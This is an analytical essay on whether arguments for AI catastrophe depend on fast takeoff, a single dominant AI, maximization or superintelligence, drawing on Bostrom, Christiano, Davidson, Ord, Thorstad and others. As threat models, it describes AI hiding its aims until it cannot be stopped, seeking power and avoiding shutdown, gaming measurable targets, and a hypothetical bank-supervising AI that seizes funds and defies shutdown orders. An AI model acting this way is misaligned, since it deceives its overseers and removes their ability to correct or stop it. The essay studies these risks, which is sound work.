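# Does the case for AI catastrophe need fast takeoff or superintelligence?

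## The classical argument and the premises it rests on

The classical argument for AI catastrophe holds that if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves, it could seize control of the world and humanity might not survive. Three writers did most to shape the argument. I. J. Good, a British statistician, contributed the idea of runaway machine improvement in the mid-1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, turned that idea into a warning in the 2000s, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the warning its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

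The classical argument makes four strong assumptions: AI improves very suddenly, one system ends up ahead of everything else, that system maximizes some quantity without limit, and it is far more intelligent than humans. Many people who worry about AI doubt at least one of these, but many critics treat doubt about any one as grounds for dismissing the worry altogether. To judge between them, we need to know why the argument needs each assumption, if it does.

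### The argument in steps

1. People build human-level AI, a system about as able as skilled humans. Designing AI is one of the things that skilled humans do, so the system can improve its own design or build a better successor.
2. Improvement feeds on itself. The result is an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI, and it ends in superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The period between human-level AI and AI far above that level is the takeoff. In the classical argument the takeoff is fast, a matter of days to months, too short for society to respond.
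3. No rival catches up in so short a time. The first superintelligence therefore gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take control of the world against all opposition.
4. The system may be misaligned, that is, it may pursue aims its developers did not intend. High intelligence does nothing to prevent this.
5. Whatever its aims, the system has reason to seek power, resources and its own survival, because these help with almost any aim. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Humans are both a possible obstacle and a store of useful material.
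6. Testing does not expose the danger in time. A misaligned AI has reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on its real aims only once nobody can stop it, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.
7. The likely result is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Where the support for the steps comes from

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which is usually dated to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and he thought an explosion would unquestionably follow. Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.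 He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The rest of the classical argument is largely an account of why that proviso might fail. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's proposal and treats the explosion itself as the source of the risk. Yudkowsky (2008) took up AI in a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks.

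The main text for the claim about aims is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which proposed the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Under this narrow definition, the thesis can hold even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to obey, because a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Yudkowsky put the thesis more boldly in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. In the list of statements that Caplan (2016) quoted and answered, orthogonality includes the denial of moral internalism, the view that recognizing a moral truth is enough to motivate a person. Caplan granted that AIs are "not automatically nice" but found the remaining statements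 too full of jargon to accept or reject.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a misaligned superintelligence can exist, but not that developers will probably build one. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. To argue that developers will probably build a misaligned one, he relies on a separate judgement that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to make than one with human-like values.

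The argument then uses instrumental convergence to explain why strange goals would lead to dangerous conduct. Bostrom names five things that help with nearly any goal: continuing to exist, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and holding more resources. An agent with a goal for the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists and still has that goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered even if it places no value on its own survival. As Yudkowsky puts it in a passage quoted by Caplan, an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", since a person is made of atoms that the AI could use. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits, and would stop when it expected to get more by destroying them.

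In an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses a story to argue that testing an AI system before release may not show whether it is safe. For years, AI systems grow more capable and spread through transport, industry and the military. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing or a drone misfiring, but smarter systems have fewer of them, and people conclude that smarter means safer. A research group then builds a more general AI and watches it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. The group releases it, and disaster follows. The lesson people drew from the accidents was true of weak systems, but it didn't hold for one that could see that good behaviour would get it released.

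Bostrom adds a variant in which the AI has no plan made long in advance. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres would achieve the goal more reliably.

The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), saw a problem with this reply. If a misaligned AI would pass every test, then no amount of testing could rule one out, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists and is biding its time. Danaher expected Bostrom, who reasons in probabilities, to want to discount the danger heavily after a long run of good results, but he did not find that qualification in the chapter. His objection shows that the treacherous turn blocks the inference from "the AI behaved well" to "the AI has good aims" but gives no reason to think the aims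 are bad, so the probability of misalignment has to be established elsewhere in the argument.

### The four premises

The argument depends on four premises that can be examined separately. One is a fast takeoff, which would leave no time for rivals to catch the leader, or for developers and governments to learn from a failure and try again. Bostrom made the point about failure in press coverage that the Oxford Martin School carries: "We may only ever get one shot at this."

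The premise that a single agent dominates rules out other powers that might hold a misaligned AI in check. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton, meaning one that faces no significant rival and can settle global policy alone. His strongest claims about unlimited resource acquisition concern singletons. He is much more careful about agents that compete with others of similar power, saying that they may find expansion is not worthwhile and that strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also treats the number of agents as a distinct issue, separating a local explosion, inside one project, from one distributed among many.

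Expected-utility maximization means always choosing the act with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed scale of value. This premise can lead an agent with a modest goal to seek resources without limit. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. The outcome scores 1 if the agent has made them and 0 if it has not, so the agent's expected utility is the probability that it has made them. If that probability is 0.999 and one more inspection would raise it to 0.9999, the inspection adds 0.0009 to expected utility, so the agent carries it out. It then keeps inspecting, acquiring whatever resources the inspections require, and stops only if some other act has a higher expected utility. An agent content with a good enough result would have stopped long before. Bostrom states the general thesis of instrumental convergence without mentioning maximization,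 claiming only that many intelligent agents are likely to seek the convergent means.

Finally, in the argument, the takeover succeeds because the AI has superhuman capability. An AI with bad aims but ordinary abilities would be like a criminal or a saboteur, and societies have ways of dealing with those. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, Betz (2017) states the premise as having the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on Earth under control, including humans. This premise also explains why confinement fails, since a superintelligence would probably see ways of manipulating the world that its keepers do not.

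These four premises are linked. Fast takeoff is the main reason for expecting a single dominant agent, because a leader that pulls ahead within weeks leaves rivals little time to catch up. An argument that drops fast takeoff but still assumes a single dominant AI needs another reason to expect one. Superhuman capability and the absence of rivals together produce the decisive strategic advantage, so if one is weakened, the argument depends more on the other.

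### What it means to need a premise

An argument needs a premise if the remaining premises don't support the conclusion without it. Even if that premise is false, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, so a critic who refutes fast takeoff has ruled out one path to catastrophe but left open whether there are others.

In the classical argument, fast takeoff ensures that nobody corrects a misaligned system in time. Fierce competition might have much the same effect by keeping developers from stopping to correct a fault, even if they had years to do so. The argument survives this substitution, but it may be weaker, because a lack of time prevents correction more reliably than competitive pressure does.

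Whether the argument needs a premise depends, too, on how strong a conclusion it is meant to support. Three claims often pass under the same name:

- Catastrophe is possible. For this it is enough to describe one coherent path that nobody can rule out.
- Catastrophe has a substantial probability, enough to weigh heavily in decisions. Here each step on the path has to be reasonably likely, or there have to be several paths.
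- Catastrophe is nearly certain if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods. This requires closing every exit, including the ones that nobody has thought of yet.

Readers of *Superintelligence* disagree about which of these Bostrom defends. The chapter that sets out the case is titled "Is the default outcome doom?". Danaher's reconstruction on Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to extinction, which he takes to mean a significant risk. Betz words the conclusion as "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion that is itself "a serious possibility". Others read the book as saying that catastrophe is likely. The first reading requires only that the four premises be possible together. Yudkowsky has come to defend the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain,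 which requires every premise to be close to certain or to have a substitute that is.

### Two ways to drop a premise

People who say that their worry "does not depend on fast takeoff" may mean either that they aren't assuming a fast takeoff will happen, or that they are assuming it won't and claim that catastrophe is still a threat.

Declining to assume a fast takeoff is very different from assuming there will not be one. Someone who merely declines the assumption can still count the danger of a fast takeoff in proportion to how likely they think it is. If they give it a one in five chance, they may even worry mostly about that possibility, just as people insure against fires they do not expect. In that case, becoming convinced that takeoff would be slow would remove most of their worry. Someone who assumes there will be no fast takeoff has to show that slow change is dangerous in its own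 right, and only this kind of argument could still hold if AI were proven to progress gradually.

Steady progress so far makes a fast takeoff less likely but does not rule it out. Someone who has seen only gradual progress may therefore reasonably decline to assume a fast takeoff, but may have no grounds for assuming there won't be one. The same distinction applies to the other premises. For example, an argument that does not assume a single dominant AI is still compatible with there being one.

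### Adamczewski on the shift in the arguments

This kind of confusion already existed by 2019, when Tom Adamczewski compared the arguments then in circulation in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which grew out of his work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He finds three features in the case that *Superintelligence* presents: the danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the aims its developers intend; AI capability makes a sharp, discontinuous jump; and the argument concludes that existential catastrophe is likely.

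On his account, most of the argument depends on the jump. It explains how one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, why trial and error cannot solve alignment, and why we should expect a treacherous turn.

Later authors dropped different parts of the argument. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting group AI Impacts, dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. In their gradual scenarios, misaligned AI spreads through the economy and human values lose influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they left open whether this would count as an existential risk. Others dropped both the jump and the alignment problem. They pointed to deliberate misuse of AI, a higher chance of war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski judged that these harms would rarely be existential in scale.

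His diagnosis is more convincing for some steps than for others. It is convincing for the decisive advantage, because that step compares the strongest AI with the next strongest, and without a jump the gap between them will usually be small. There may be exceptions, because a discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, and progress can be fast without one. On a steep enough trend, a lead of a few months might be wide. The gradual scenarios depend instead on the gap between AI systems and humans, which can open even if the AI systems stay level with each other.

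The treacherous turn depends less on a jump in capability than Adamczewski suggests. The reasoning behind his claim is that gradual progress would produce AI systems that try to deceive people and do it badly, and that people would heed the warning. But in Bostrom's story, capability rises gradually for decades, including in the sandbox, and only the behaviour changes suddenly. For the story to work, either no earlier system makes a clumsy attempt at deception, or people see one and carry on regardless. A jump in capability would make the first likely, but other causes could also lead to one or the other.

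Adamczewski also remarked that the newer arguments had generally been made in less detail than the early ones. Bostrom defended his steps in a book, while the newer arguments were spread over short pieces. A reader who was persuaded by the book but later doubted the jump could therefore not simply carry the same confidence over to a gradual scenario, even though the conclusion sounded much the same. This is partly why Adamczewski asked people who prioritize AI risk which argument actually persuades them.

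Some of that detail came later. Three years on, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the case in numbered claims so that she could list the gaps in it. Her first claim is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. This still concerns superhuman systems, but goal-directedness is a looser condition than full expected-utility maximization. However, one of the reasons she records for expecting goal-directed systems is the set of "coherence arguments", which hold that a system with some goal-directedness would become more strongly goal-directed over time.

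## What fast takeoff means and how well it is supported

In the classical argument, a fast takeoff explains why rivals cannot catch the leader and why nobody has time to correct a mistake. Critics who reject this premise are often arguing against a sudden leap in what AI can do. A takeoff can be fast without such a leap, and the case for a fast takeoff is stronger.

### Speed and continuity

Takeoff speed refers to how long the takeoff lasts, while continuity refers to how closely progress follows the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a break from that trend in years. An advance that achieves at once what would have taken ten years on the old trend is a ten-year discontinuity.

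Speed and continuity can combine in four ways, and Sammy Martin's essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives historical examples of three. Guns improved slowly and continuously. The fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and far less accurately. A long series of small inventions led from it to the rifle. Nuclear weapons were fast and discontinuous. A fission bomb doesn't work until several breakthroughs come together, and the first working one released more than a thousand times the energy of any ordinary bomb. Powered flight was discontinuous but slow to have a large effect. The Wright brothers made several breakthroughs within a few years, which Martin attributes mainly to how few people were working on the problem, but aircraft took decades more to become an ordinary means of travel.

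Progress can be both fast and continuous. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) explains a model by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's forecast, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI that is significantly better than humans follows one to twelve months later. No step breaks with the trend, so progress is gradual up to human-level AI, and the takeoff that follows is fast or close to it.

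The speed comes from the number of copies. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system can run a great many copies on the same chips. In a worked example that Alexander quotes, the number is 100 million. The example starts from 20,000 good researchers who double the efficiency of AI software about every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. It then supposes that each doubling will take a hundred times as much work by the time human-level AI arrives, because the easy improvements will already have been made. The copies could do those 4 million researcher-years of work in a month or less if the work divides neatly among them.

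That last condition matters a great deal. Alexander found that most changes to the model's inputs moved the dates without removing the acceleration. But the acceleration disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way, or that the tasks AI cannot do hold up all the others. It also disappeared under the model's own "conservative" settings.

This loop does not require a discontinuity. Martin argues that before an AI can speed up research enormously, a weaker one will speed it up a little, so the acceleration starts early and builds. A jump would need a threshold below which AI's attempts to improve AI die out and above which each improvement leads to more, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky saw a hint of such a threshold in evolution, since chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA but only humans build rockets. Paul Christiano replies, and Martin agrees,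 that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for engineering ability, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain. AI developers already aim for useful abilities, so they have no such neglected gain to find. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, given how rare such jumps are in technology generally, but considers the question open.

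### The feedback loop

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion is a single equation:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and p determines how much gains in capability speed up further gains. Suppose A starts at 1 and is initially rising at a rate of 1 per year.

- If p = ½, the first doubling takes about ten months, the next fourteen, and the one after that twenty. Progress continues but fades.
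- If p = 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. This is exponential growth.
- If p = 2, the first doubling takes six months, the next three, and the one after that six weeks. The curve reaches infinity at the end of the first year, at what mathematicians call a vertical asymptote or singularity.

Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether p is above or below 1 depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which AI does all AI research and the stock of computer chips is fixed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper.

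The toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, the four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If instead each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. The tipping point between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

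Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson describe the same balance with r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research and its copies do not get in each other's way, p = 2 − 1/r. So r = 1 gives exponential growth, a higher r gives an explosion, and a lower r gives growth that fades.

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly the rate at which leading AI was already improving in 2025. If r is 3, progress speeds up instead, and the next four doublings take 19, 12, under 8 and under 5 days.

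The best evidence on the value of r comes from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to allow for improvements these studies miss, and their best guess for AI software today is about 1 to 4. They expect r to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.

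The weakest point in this estimate is that all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. If that growth made the discoveries possible by allowing more and larger experiments, r would drop once the growth stopped. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that useful experiments may have to grow along with the best systems, in which case more efficient software would help less.

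### The time round the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality it comes in rounds. Someone has to design the next system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. The philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) and calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't produce a vertical asymptote, however large they are. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough. Rounds of one year, six months, three months and so on add up to two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly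 when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and capability rises without bound. If the rounds shorten fast enough, each need add only the same small amount as the last. If they don't, even very large gains in every round won't produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, may take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system better. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades. He therefore expects growth in any explosion to speed up while AI shortens generation times, settle into a faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and then level off.

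This result rules out far less than it might seem to, because the classical argument needs only a takeoff too short for society to respond. In the exploding version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, take just under eight months, and the last doubling takes about six hours. If each doubling took at least two weeks, the same improvement would take about thirteen months. With a minimum of three months per doubling, it would take five years. So the premise depends less on whether growth is infinite in the model than on how short the doublings can get.

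Ord also points out in his Forethought paper that AI research would not need to accelerate continuously to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which he thinks its main defenders have not provided. The philosopher David Chalmers relied on a single example, arguing that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.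 But one example from early in a field's history, when easy discoveries remain, is weak evidence that growth can last. Bostrom inferred from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, that constant effort had kept producing such gains, but the effort had risen enormously.

Thorstad's most familiar argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Eth and Davidson include this effect in their model, however, and the semiconductor figures show that returns can stay well above the tipping point despite it. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times,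 so each doubling of effort still yielded roughly five doublings of hardware.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs. This conclusion depends on the scale used. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. People who predict an explosion face the same problem, because a "thousandfold" increase in intelligence has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale.

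Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot go any faster, the whole process is only ten times faster. For AI research, the slow tenth might be training runs, building chip factories or decisions that people insist on making themselves. Restricting the loop to software avoids the factories and much of Thorstad's point about physical limits, but not the training runs. But Ord considers even a tenfold speed-up dangerous. Thorstad's example would rule out a takeoff in days, but not one that fits decades of ordinary progress into a few years. His paper is persuasive against the more extreme claim, which is its target.

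### What the measurements show in 2026

AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and all the figures cover only one company. They also measure AI's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about a third faster. Automating each later quarter in the same way would add far more speed than the first.

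Broader measures of capability show one acceleration followed by steady progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. An update in September 2026 put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. An explosion in progress ought to make this rate climb, though nobody knows how much research ability a point represents.

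The organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, the best models had reached the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

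Even a perfect version of this measure would be a poor gauge of an explosion. Ord's Forethought paper explains that a system could reach an infinite horizon by making no mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses, yet still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord also shows that data, however accurate, cannot confirm or exclude an explosion unless one assumes a particular shape for the curve. Monthly growth that rose from 10% to 20% to 30% would look like the approach to a vertical asymptote, but continuing the pattern would never produce one. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least bear directly on how fast the loop can go.

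### How much weight the premise can carry

There is little evidence for a discontinuity, and good reason to think a literal singularity will not happen. A takeoff of several months driven by software is a serious possibility, but it requires r to stay above 1 while the supply of chips is nearly fixed, and each round of the loop to shorten to weeks or less. Nobody knows whether either condition would hold. Even the best-studied estimate of r, the one for image recognition, has a range that includes both fading and explosive progress. The evidence doesn't justify confidently predicting a fast takeoff or ruling one out.

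If catastrophe required a fast takeoff, this uncertainty would cap the risk. Someone who gave fast takeoff a 25% chance could not put the probability of catastrophe above 25%, and would have to lower it further to allow for the chance that the AI is not misaligned. The cap no longer applies if the argument can replace fast takeoff with another premise. Thorstad commends recent attempts to do this, but he thinks they have more to prove than the classical argument. They have to explain how AI could come to dominate when rivals and governments have had years to react, and how systems without extraordinary powers could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its prospects. He points out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that.

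## How misaligned AI could end in catastrophe when progress is gradual

If takeoff is not fast, anyone arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe has to explain how it could end up in control after people had years to notice the danger and respond. The earliest writers to make this argument without assuming an intelligence explosion gave only part of that explanation.

The machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) in response to sceptics who dismissed AI safety because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to pose an existential risk even if she had known an explosion was impossible. She kept nearly everything else in the classical argument, including instrumental convergence and the difficulty of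 giving an AI the right goals. An AI with internet access could also copy itself onto thousands of computers, making it very hard to shut down. In one real example she gave, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal, and the result was a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers.

Krakovna argues briefly that governments and universities respond slowly to change, so they may not keep up with an AI that reaches human level or beyond "over months or even years". This is easy to believe if the change takes months, but the claim would need more support if it took a decade. She lists dangers but not the events that would lead from a faulty system to catastrophe. She drops the classical argument's assumption of fast takeoff, but she still expects AI to go well beyond human ability, because developers have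 reasons to keep improving it until they reach physical limits.

In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), Alex Mennen asked whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage before an intelligence explosion began. An explosion starts when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while an AI can take over when it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Either could happen first, depending on which skill is easier for machines. An AI might find a weakness that no human would think of, or become good enough at another branch of engineering to build machines that outcompete people. It might also choose not to build a more intelligent successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its preferences. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, which counts against Mennen's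 suggestion that it might be unusually hard for machines, though writing code is only part of AI research.

Mennen acknowledged that without an intelligence explosion, an AI would surpass humans by a smaller margin, so its attempt at a takeover would be more likely to fail. People would also have a better chance of containing it, foreseeing problems and intervening when something went wrong. After a reader's comment, he added that a slower process would leave time for several AIs, perhaps many, to gain a decisive advantage over humans without gaining one over each other. Paul Christiano based an account of catastrophe on this kind of situation.

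### A "slow" takeoff of a few years

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano had already explained why he expected AI to arrive gradually. He defined a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes him, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate of recent decades. Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and would have called one lasting a few years moderate.

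The essay's main reason is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. The weaker version should therefore come first and transform the economy before the stronger one exists. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that inventions have forerunners but denied that the forerunners have to be nearly as useful. His examples included the first nuclear pile and the Wright brothers.

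Christiano seems to have become less confident in a slow takeoff since then. In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who is apparently Christiano raises the chance of a fast takeoff, in the essay's sense, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. The commenter puts nearly all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and gives a truly abrupt leap less than a 10% chance. So even in the gradual future Christiano has in mind, people would have only a few years in a world that AI is already changing very quickly.

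### When the measure replaces the goal

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways that gradual AI progress could go wrong. One arises because trial and error works well only for goals that can be measured soon. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, but there is no quick way to score attempts to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. Machine learning can search through enormous numbers of strategies, so it widens the gap between getting what people can measure and getting what they want.

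Christiano's examples include companies, investors, police and legislators. A financial regulator would fit the pattern too. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of supervising its banks. People want banks that are sound and honest, but nobody can measure soundness from month to month, so the developers train the system to reduce things they can count, such as customer complaints, bank failures and reported losses.

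At first this works. The system reads every transaction, catches frauds that human examiners missed and spots weak banks early. But as it gets better at reducing the numbers, it finds easier ways to do so. Complaints fall if the form is harder to complete, and bank failures fall if a failing bank quietly merges with a healthy one. The system can adopt these methods without malice or a sinister plan, because they score well.

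Officials notice some of this and repair the measures by adding customer surveys, surprise audits and a rule against hidden mergers. The repairs work for a while. Meanwhile, the banks use AI to design their products, which become too complicated for human auditors to follow, so the government automates the audits as well. Christiano considers this the decisive step, because correcting the measures has itself become a task that AI performs by trial and error, towards a measurable target of its own.

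By then it is hard to go back. The experienced examiners have retired, and pension funds and foreign lenders rely on the system's approvals. A country that returned to human supervision would have slower and costlier banks than its neighbours. Many people suspect that something is wrong, but the published figures are good and people really are getting richer for a while, so informed observers disagree. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone recognizes that things have gone wrong. If the same process spreads across companies, police forces and parliaments, people eventually have no real influence on where their society is going.

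The early part of this story resembles ordinary life, which makes it believable but also open to an objection. Schools teach to the test and companies make their quarterly figures look better than they are, and societies have survived both. Christiano himself says that the forces taking control from people would not at first look very different from corporate lobbying. His case therefore depends on the claim that human correction, which has so far kept such distortions within limits, will stop working once the systems are too complicated for people to understand. This fear is reasonable, but he describes the breakdown more than he shows that it would happen. The story also leaves open how bad the result would be, since a society that pursues the wrong measures might still be prosperous.

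### When training selects for influence

Christiano's other story ends much more violently. Training a modern AI system means repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score. Developers who trained an AI to supervise banks this way could end up with any of several systems. One aims to keep banks sound, another to produce good figures, and a third to gain as much control as it can. The third also has good reason to produce good figures, because it would otherwise be replaced. All three score well, so the developers can't tell from the score which one they have.

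Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He expects they could be common because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its training score. Even then, it would understand the goal imperfectly, and a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a little more understanding. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear without a special effort to prevent it, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

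Misaligned AI would be difficult to remove, because a test for good behaviour also rewards AI that only appears to behave well. If a government gives more authority to supervisors that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain authority. Detection works only while the people or programs doing it can outthink the system they are checking. If people need AI to do the checking, the AI checkers come under the same pressure to look good.

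In the bank example, the system gives sensible advice for years, so ministers consult it more widely and then give it the power to freeze accounts and set the reserves that banks must hold. Occasionally, a system of this kind fails badly in public. For example, an AI supervisor in one region starts seizing funds when officials try to shut it down. Engineers replace it, and people broadly understand that others might do the same, but nobody knows how many, and replacing them all would be expensive. Christiano adds that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see one large enough to frighten them into acting.

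So far, AI systems have had reason to behave well, because people could shut down a system that misbehaved and carry on without it. That changes once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The change would probably become apparent during some other emergency, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. Suppose an attack disables several large banks. The AI supervising their systems stops following instructions because it now has more to gain from controlling what remains than from keeping its operators' approval. Payment and trading systems face conditions unlike any in their training, and many fail even though they have no harmful goals. People panic and withdraw what money they can, which makes the failures worse. The government orders the supervising AI to release the frozen accounts, but it does not comply, and the agencies that would enforce the order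 depend on similar systems.

Societies have recovered from financial crises and wars, but in Christiano's catastrophe powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. He also allows for a quieter version, in which there is no obvious disaster but military leaders find one day that nobody carries out their orders.

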